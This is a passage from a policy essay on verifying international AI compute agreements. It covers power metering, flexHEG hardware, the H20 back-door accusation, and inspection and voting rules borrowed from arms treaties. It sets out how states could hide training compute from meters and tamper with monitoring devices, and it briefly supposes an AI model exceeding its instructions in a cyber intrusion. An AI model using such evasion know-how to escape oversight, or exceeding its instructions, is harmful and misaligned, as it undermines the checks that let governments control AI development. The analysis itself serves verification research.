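Inspectors multiply the scores together and raise an alarm only if the product exceeds 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 scores 5, so four such windows in a row give 625 and a fifth raises the alarm at 3,125. An ordinary window with p = 0.5 scores about 0.7 and lowers the product. If the windows are independent, a compliant site has at most one chance in a thousand of ever setting off the alarm. Three of 2,000 simulated compliant sites set it off within a day, which is consistent with that limit.

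Governments could write this formula into an agreement, which would make it harder for an accuser to publish one odd five-minute window as evidence. But the guarantee would fail if false alarms clustered, as they might in a real building. Kimpson and colleagues also found that power management in an Nvidia A100 chip produces its own slow rhythm, which could make innocent work look like training. They suggest keeping a list of each building's harmless rhythms. Inspectors would need more access to compile it, so protecting an innocent state from false alarms would also expose more of its secrets.

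Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. A building's energy use E depends on the number of operations C, the energy per operation r, and the overhead E₀, which includes cooling:

E = r × C + E₀

A power meter measures only the energy used. The operator can change how much energy each computation takes through the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same reading is consistent with very different amounts of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on A100 chips. In the worst case, metering could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, a figure above 100 per cent because hidden work could use a faster number format. One schedule they tested hid at least 41 per cent. Rerunning the declared work under known conditions, along with other restrictions,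 reduced the room for hidden work to 5.9 per cent.

The 1,000 H100 chips in the earlier example could have done 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in thirty days. If the same percentages held for them, power readings alone could miss 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP or more, enough for a run that MIRI's draft would ban. Adding the other checks would reduce that to about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This would show that the state had not trained a new model above the 10^24 limit, but not that it had stayed within the 10^23 limit for retraining an older one.

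### Hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious idea is to put a security processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. Aarne and Petrie call such systems flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, control which other chips it connects to, and sign a statement that it followed the rules. Inspectors would need to see only that statement, so this design could leak less information than any other.

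Each side would have to trust the processor, and governments have reason to be careful. Aarne and Petrie cite the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals design the processor together and justify each choice to one another. Alternatively, each bloc could build its own processor. Every signal would pass through both, and the device would lock if their results differed. They suggest that using two processors might raise the extra cost from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

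Using processors from rival blocs would make false evidence hard to produce, because one bloc's processor could not sign a false statement without the other's agreement. But requiring agreement would create a new means of sabotage, since a bloc could make its processor disagree on purpose and shut down its rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in letting one bloc alone build the processors for another's chips, because a hidden flaw might let the builder restrict those chips.

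Factory inspections would catch some tampering. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart and testing one finished device in every thousand. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. The chance would be 95 per cent for 3,000 altered devices, but only 0.1 per cent for one. Aarne and Petrie warn that an attacker might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model.

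In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of on-chip checks in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote that the tamper-resistant sensors and signed monitoring software these checks rely on "do not yet exist".

### China's accusation against the H20

The idea of monitoring chips became the basis of an accusation on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors (hidden means of access or control) in its H20 chip. Washington had reversed its ban on selling the chip to China about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

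The regulator relied on what Americans had said about chips. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features. It added that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It did not name the experts or describe a flaw found in an H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and, a few days later, that they had "kill switches" (Sun, 2025, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of 'Kill Switches' in AI Chips*).

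The fear had some basis, because researchers openly propose such devices as a safety measure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), published that September, describes a chip with thousands of security blocks that could stop it from working. Petrie had earlier proposed a quicker version that would use security hardware already on chips. But these proposals are not evidence that Nvidia had installed an off-switch.

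China also had a commercial reason to discourage buyers, because it wanted its companies to use Chinese chips. The accusation could have been a pretext, a sincere worry or both. The regulator summoned the company and asked for documents. This mild response fits a sincere worry, but it also warned buyers without the regulator having to prove anything.

Nvidia could not easily have proved that its chips had no back door. Outsiders would have needed a chip's full design and a way to confirm that the factory had followed it. Sharing the design would expose Nvidia's most valuable secrets, and Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its design among the unsolved technical problems. Anyone can therefore easily accuse a chipmaker of hiding a back door, and a state that wants to resist monitoring can use that accusation to reject the hardware.

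A tool that only measures is easier to defend than one that can also switch a chip off. Baker and colleagues advise caution about combining the two functions and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If Washington alone could disable chips in Chinese data centres, Beijing would be right to see the monitoring system as a weapon, even if the measurements were accurate.

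### What governments could use now, and how long the rest would take

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They assumed that cheating would be fairly easy because states could train large models across many small sites and improve their algorithms quickly. They were much less hopeful about AI weapons, where they expected verification to be "very limited" at first and still limited after five years. Technology will therefore probably not settle accusations under the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

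Political agreement on monitoring could take longer than the engineering. The IAEA got its standard inspection agreement in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding. Researchers spent two decades helping to design monitoring for the nuclear test ban treaty. Daley thinks that is too long for AI, and recommends starting joint tests before any treaty exists. Rival experts would measure what each system detects and what information it leaks, so that opponents could not raise a new technical objection whenever agreement came close.

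Governments can already use intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff, which Baker and colleagues count as three of their six layers of verification. These sources are most useful for finding what other monitors miss. AI research needs fewer chips than a large training run, so it is harder to see from outside, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

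Secret intelligence and testimony are the easiest sources for an accuser to misuse. Outsiders often cannot check the intelligence, and a witness may lie, as Curveball did. Whistleblowers and interviews can help expose a secret project, but they cannot prove that none exists.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. In 2026 an accused state could still open its data centres and let inspectors count the chips and interview its engineers. But it would have to reveal more to the governments it has most reason to fear than it would with network taps or a trusted facility.

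## Rules on who may accuse, who judges and who may act

Even with better monitoring, governments would still have to decide who may demand an inspection, who judges the result and who may punish a breach. Engineers have mostly left those questions to diplomats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for example, puts enforcement outside its scope. Existing weapons agreements offer several answers, although governments have never tried some of the best ones.

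| Agreement | What an accuser can set in motion | Who decides | Risk to an abusive accuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspection of any site at short notice | 31 of 41 council members can stop it | May have to pay some of the cost |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | Inspection of a suspected test site | 30 of 51 council members must approve it | Costs, and loss of some treaty rights |
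| IAEA safeguards | Report to the UN Security Council | A majority of the Board | None |
| New START | Confidential talks | Both governments must agree | None |
| India-Pakistan pledge | Nothing | Nobody | None |

### Inspections that only a large majority can stop

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member can demand a short-notice challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team reaches its border. The Executive Council of 41 member states has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if at least three-quarters of all its members vote to stop it, and only if it finds the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". The accuser and the accused cannot vote.

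Blocking a request takes three quarters of the 41 members, or 31 votes, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members decline to vote against it. Even an accused state with many friends would have to admit the inspectors. It could use managed access, which means shielding secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it would then have to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. The treaty's annex also lets the state wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive at the border before opening the site, which is long enough to cover up secret equipment and perhaps to remove evidence.

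Afterwards the Council considers whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to accuse. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay some of the cost, but this would matter little to a wealthy government.

Nobody has tested these rules. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. Governments asked for improvised missions instead, in countries including Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia and Ukraine.

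Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International asked why the United States had not first requested a challenge inspection of Syria's chemical sites if it knew enough about them to bomb them in 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses his question. One likely reason is that inspectors had visited the research centre at Barzah five months before the bombing and seen no breach. An accuser that expects inspectors to find nothing has reason not to send them, whether the accused has hidden the evidence or never had any. The Convention does not oblige a government to request an inspection before taking other measures.

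Disuse has also left the challenge inspection system unready. By the end of May 2025, according to the OPCW, 51 of the 193 members had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 20 had not provided usable visa information. Inspectors could be held up at the border for days. Members of an AI agreement could avoid such delays by settling visas, entry points and lists of acceptable inspectors before the agreement took effect.

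### Inspections that need approval

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty makes inspections harder to start by requiring at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to approve one within 96 hours of the request. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the inspectors must reach its border within six days of the request.

An accuser must base its inspection request on data from the treaty's monitoring network, "relevant technical information" from its own satellites and sensors, or both, and must hand over all the supporting data. A defector's story like Curveball's could not justify an inspection by itself. If the Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to sit on the Council. These penalties are stronger than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention because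 they would limit the accuser's ability to make another such request.

During the negotiations, some governments opposed letting members use evidence from their own satellites and sensors. FAS's *Article IV*, a commentary on the treaty's verification rules, explains that they expected the best-equipped states to use such evidence selectively. The final text allows this evidence but also gives every member access to "all data, both raw and processed" from the shared network of seismographs and other detectors, so a small country can check a superpower's claim.

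An AI agreement could not copy this rule exactly, because detailed power readings from a data centre may expose a model's design, while a seismic record reveals little besides the explosion or earthquake that caused it. Members could instead share the detection method, the number of monitored sites and the number of alarms, while the inspectorate kept the raw readings.

Nobody has used the test-ban treaty's inspection rules either, because the treaty has never entered into force. It needs ratification by 44 named states and still lacks nine of these ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

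The voting rule can decide whether an inspection happens. Suppose an AI agreement has a council of 15 states, none of them the accuser or the accused. Five always support the accuser, five always support the accused, and each of the other five has an even chance of voting either way.

| Rule | Votes needed | Chance that the inspection goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead unless three quarters object | 12 to stop it | 100% |
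| Simple majority must approve | 8 to approve it | 50% |
| The test-ban treaty's proportion must approve | 9 to approve it | 19% |
| Every member must approve | 15 to approve it | 0% |

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is the best of these for AI, provided that managed access is good enough. A needless inspection then does the accused state little harm, while a blocked one leaves the suspicion unresolved and gives the accuser a reason to act alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests limiting the intrusion by having inspectors examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. Sanctions do far more damage to an innocent state, so they should need a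 positive vote by a large majority.

### Boards and private commissions

At the IAEA, inspectors establish the facts, the Board of Governors decides whether they amount to a breach, and the Security Council decides how to respond. The agency's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Council, but in practice the Board chooses when to report, as it did with Iran in 2025 and 2026. The Board cannot authorise force, and no state can veto its decisions.

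But a finding can make an action seem legitimate even if the body never approved it, as the IAEA Board's vote of June 2025 did for Israel's attack on Iran. An AI council could state in every finding that it authorises only the measures listed there. This would not stop a determined attacker, but it would make the finding harder to cite as justification.

Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries discussed complaints confidentially in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which normally met twice a year. Russia complained there that the United States had stopped counting some submarine launch tubes and bombers under the treaty without properly converting them. Confidentiality lets an accuser withdraw a mistaken charge without embarrassment, and it keeps the charge from being used as a public pretext.

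The commission had no judge, however, and either side could stop attending. Russia called off a session in late 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026. The US-China AI incident channel would have the same weakness. An AI agreement could require an accuser to raise its concern privately first, then let either side take the dispute to the inspectorate after a short, fixed period.

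### Evidence taken by force

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Corfu and the mainland, and more than 40 sailors died. Albania would not let the Royal Navy sweep the strait until the two sides had agreed on the area to be swept. Three weeks after the explosions the navy went in anyway, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by, and cut 22 mines. Britain argued that it had needed to secure the evidence before the culprits or the Albanian authorities removed it.

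In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice (1949) rejected Britain's claimed right to intervene in Albania to collect evidence. It called such a right "the manifestation of a policy of force" and warned that it would be "reserved for the most powerful States". The court ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty, but treated the ruling itself as sufficient redress.

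The Court nevertheless relied on the mines as evidence. The British sweep had shown that the minefield was new and that the mines matched the damage to the ships. Albania had been watching the strait so closely that, in the Court's view, nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge, and it had not warned the ships. The Court held Albania responsible and later ordered it to pay compensation, which Albania refused to do for more than 40 years.

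The ruling therefore condemned the method but still let the accuser benefit from it. A government that broke into a rival's data centre to copy training logs could hope for a similar result. If an AI council ignored such logs, it might overlook proof of a dangerous project. As a compromise, it could accept them as grounds for an inspection but not as proof of a breach. The accuser would get a faster inspection, and inspectors would catch forged logs by comparing them with the records on site.

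The Court also set standards of proof that would suit an AI dispute. Britain's most serious charge was that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Britain's main witness was a former Yugoslav naval officer, and the Court sent experts to check his account. The judges found the evidence too weak for a charge of "such exceptional gravity". They accepted indirect evidence for the lesser charge, that Albania had known about the mines.

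According to the International Court of Justice, an accuser that cannot enter the territory where the evidence lies should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact". Those inferences must still leave no room for reasonable doubt, and the accused state's control of the territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof. Under these standards, a government would have to explain an undeclared computing cluster on its territory. A poor explanation would count against it but would not prove that it had trained a banned model.

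### A promise not to attack monitored sites

India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 that protects nuclear sites without using inspectors. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) states that each country must "refrain from undertaking, encouraging or participating in" any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January, the two countries exchange the latitude and longitude of their sites. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that the latest exchange was the 35th in a row.

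India and Pakistan's pledge not to attack each other's nuclear installations has survived serious fighting, most recently from 7 to 10 May 2025, according to The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations*. But NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that each government has questioned whether the other's list of installations is complete. Nobody can check the lists. The pledge covers every nuclear installation, listed or not, so a government loses no protection by leaving one out.

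In an AI agreement, a promise not to attack should cover only sites that the owner has declared and opened to monitoring. Governments would then have a reason to declare their chips, rather than fearing that the declaration would serve as a target list. The promise should also rule out cyber sabotage, since a rival would probably try that before using missiles. A site would lose protection if the host expelled the monitors or a large majority of the council found a serious breach, but an accusation by one member would not be enough.

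This would conflict with the deterrence that some advocates want. Scher and colleagues favour gathering AI chips in declared facilities partly because they would be easier to disable there if their owner broke the agreement. A state that expects its declared sites to be bombed first has reason to hide some of its chips.

The South Asian record is only modest evidence that such a promise would hold. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and bombing a reactor could spread radiation across their shared border. A strike on a data centre would not spread radiation, so restraint would depend more on the promise itself.

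### What an AI agreement could borrow

An inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention has "the sole purpose of determining facts". Inspectors who cannot recommend sanctions or war are easier to trust, and an accused government has less reason to keep them out. But someone must still be able to name the culprit, and in Syria Russian vetoes ended the mandate of the one body that could. An AI agreement should set up its attribution body at the start, with a mandate that no single government can end.

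Attribution would also be harder for AI than for chemical weapons. Investigators might trace an intrusion to a model and still not know whether its government ordered the attack, its company did, or the model went beyond its instructions. They could identify the model from server logs, but they would need orders, contracts or testimony to establish who was behind the attack. They should report separate findings on the model, the company and the state, so that strong evidence about the model does not make a charge against the state look stronger than it is.

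Each finding should also carry a published probability. Phrases like "credible evidence" let a government that thinks a breach 15 per cent likely sound as sure as one that thinks it 90 per cent likely. Accusers could state probabilities too, and the inspectorate could score them once it knew the truth. Weather forecasters use the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the breach was real and 0 if it was not, and lower scores are better. A government that believes a breach is 15 per cent likely can expect a score of about 0.13 if it says so, and about 0.69 if it claims 90 per cent. Honesty always gives the best expected score. An accuser looking for an excuse might not care about its score, but its allies could check that score before joining the next set of sanctions.

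Several existing rules protect the accused state's right to reply. Under the test-ban treaty, the state sees the draft inspection report and has 48 hours to comment, and the inspectorate attaches the state's comments to the final version. The state can also point out secrets unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may also have their views attached. A similar rule on dissent might have spared the OPCW much of the damage from the leaked assessment of the Douma cylinders, because readers would have seen Henderson's objections and the answers to them in one place.

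Penalties should rise in steps. Under the test-ban treaty, members can ask a violator to correct the problem, then suspend its rights, then recommend "collective measures which are in conformity with international law". They can also take the matter to the United Nations. An AI agreement could add tighter monitoring and a freeze on new chips. Each penalty should end automatically once inspectors confirm that the violator has complied, unless a large majority votes to extend it. By contrast, a single veto could keep the sanctions on Iraq in place.

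It is tempting to penalise every accuser that turns out to be wrong, but this would silence honest ones. Let B be what an accuser gains if inspectors confirm its suspicion, F the penalty if they do not, and p the probability that it is right. It should accuse only if:

p > F / (F + B)

If an accuser gains 10 from a correct accusation and loses 1 from a false one, a suspicion of 10 per cent is enough to make accusing worthwhile. If a false accusation also loses 10, the accuser needs to be more than 50 per cent sure and will keep quiet about a 15 per cent suspicion, which may well deserve an inspection. Both weapons treaties sensibly penalise abuse rather than error. For AI, the clearest forms of abuse would be withholding or falsifying evidence, repeating a charge that inspectors have refuted without offering new evidence, and attacking while an inspection is under way.

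### One allegation under two procedures

Suppose country A's satellites discover an undeclared building in country B that holds about 1,000 H100 chips. A suspects that B has just begun training a model that will exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP. In fact, B's army is using the chips to run finished models. B has broken its duty to declare the site, but the more serious charge is false.

Under the weak procedure, as in the MIRI draft, inspections need the council's approval, but any member may attack on evidence it considers credible. The strong procedure combines the rules suggested above.

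| Day | Weak procedure | Strong procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A announces that B is training a banned model and says its evidence is secret | A gives the inspectorate its images and puts the chance of a banned run at 60%; B receives a copy |
| 1 | B denies everything | Too few members object to stop an inspection; B switches the chips off and preserves its records |
| 3 | A's allies impose sanctions | B admits that it should have declared the site and explains what the chips do |
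| 4 | B gives the same explanation, and A calls it a lie | Inspectors count the chips and check a random sample of the records |
| 8 | With the council still divided over an inspection, A bombs the building and cites an emergency | B receives the draft report and has 48 hours to comment |
| 10 | B retaliates | The inspectorate reports that the site was undeclared and puts the chance of a banned run at 3% |
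| 14 | Inspectors reach the ruins and cannot tell what the chips were doing | The council orders permanent monitoring of the site and suspends B's vote until it has declared all its chips |

Under the strong procedure, A faces no penalty because it disclosed its evidence and was honest about its doubts. If A had wanted an excuse to cripple B's computing industry, it would have had to explain why it still wanted to bomb a site whose chips were off.

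Switching off the chips would cost an innocent state little in this case. Assuming a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, leaving 1,000 chips idle for four days would cost $192,000. The inspectorate could repay this or charge it to an abusive accuser. The rule would need exceptions for hospitals and other essential services, and inspectors would have to reach those sites sooner.

Suppose B really is training a banned model, refuses to switch off the chips and stops the inspectors at the border. At 50 per cent utilisation, the run would pass the limit on day 24. The other members would know about the refusal by day 1, which would leave about three weeks for sanctions, a freeze on chip supplies and an appeal to the Security Council. A determined government might finish the run anyway, whereas the bombing on day 8 would have stopped it about a third of the way to the limit.

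A refusal is better evidence of guilt under the strong procedure. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of guilty states refuse inspectors under either procedure. Under the weak one, 60 per cent of innocent states also refuse because they fear spying and bombing. Under the strong one, which protects them better, only 20 per cent do. If A initially puts the probability of guilt at 60 per cent, a refusal raises it to 69 per cent under the weak procedure and 87 per cent under the strong one. Rules that protect innocent states would therefore also help governments identify real violators.

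### What caution costs

A careful procedure will still let some violators escape. Suppose 100 states are accused and 30 of them are violators. A weak procedure leads to attacks on 25 violators and 40 innocent states, while a careful one leads to attacks on 18 violators and three innocent states. The careful procedure misses seven more violators but spares 37 more innocent states, so it is better unless missing a violator is more than about five times as bad as attacking an innocent state.

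These numbers are invented to illustrate the dispute. Someone who thinks any missed run could end the world will prefer the weak procedure, although that fear is much more plausible for a very large secret project than for 1,000 chips.

Syria is the strongest evidence that cautious procedures can fail. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention tried and failed for about a decade to make Syria comply. In January 2026, after the government had changed, inspectors found 14 large storage containers at a military base. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had already warned the new authorities that some undeclared items there might count as chemical weapons (OPCW 2026).

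Russia's vetoes helped to shield Syria from punishment, and a violator with a powerful friend could expect similar help in an AI dispute. But the vetoes did not stop inspectors from gathering evidence. An AI agreement could limit the effect of vetoes by excluding them from inspections, findings and milder penalties. The Security Council's permanent members could still veto the use of force, because no AI agreement could take away that power under the UN Charter. The missile strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018 left undeclared weapons behind, so force did not solve the problem there either.

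### When an AI project moves faster than inspectors

Delay would be a more serious weakness for AI than for chemical weapons, because a large cluster can finish a forbidden run within days. Let L be the limit on training, r the peak speed of one chip, u its utilisation and T the time in seconds before inspectors can stop the run. The largest cluster that they can stop in time has:

N = L / (r × u × T) chips

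With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, 990 TFLOP/s per chip and 50 per cent utilisation, a four-day procedure can stop a run before it reaches the limit on clusters of up to about 5,800 chips. A duty to switch the chips off within one day raises this to about 23,000 chips. Both figures assume that the accuser notices the run when it starts, and they fall by half if the accuser notices it halfway through.

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate clusters of around 10,000 H100s. If they are right, a one-day pause would cover most of the clusters that a state could hope to hide, and governments could monitor the larger ones from the start. A state could ignore the order to switch off, but the others would know within a day that it had refused the order rather than misunderstood it.

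Construction is another warning sign. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), so governments could ask questions while the building was still going up. This would help less if a state bought chips gradually and spread them among existing buildings, or if better algorithms made small clusters dangerous.

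Scher and colleagues set the deadlines in their draft in hours and days, hoping that members will wait for a ruling before attacking. They acknowledge that no agreement can prevent a government from doing what it thinks its security requires.

### Whether great powers would obey

No procedure can force the United States or China to accept an adverse finding. The United States ignored the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling that American support for rebels in Nicaragua was unlawful, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Finke expects reputational damage to be the main thing holding a great power to an AI agreement, unless the members can switch off each other's chips.

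Concern for reputation has only sometimes restrained powerful governments. It did not stop the invasion of Iraq, though memories of that war helped keep Britain from striking Syria in 2013. An accuser often needs other governments' bases, trade restrictions or votes, and those governments can refuse to help until inspectors have reported. This would work only if they promised in advance to withhold support from any member that attacks before an inspection it could have requested.

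Such a promise would protect small states most. China and the United States can already deter an attack, so their main reason to accept the procedure would be the chance to disprove a false charge before the other side acted on it.
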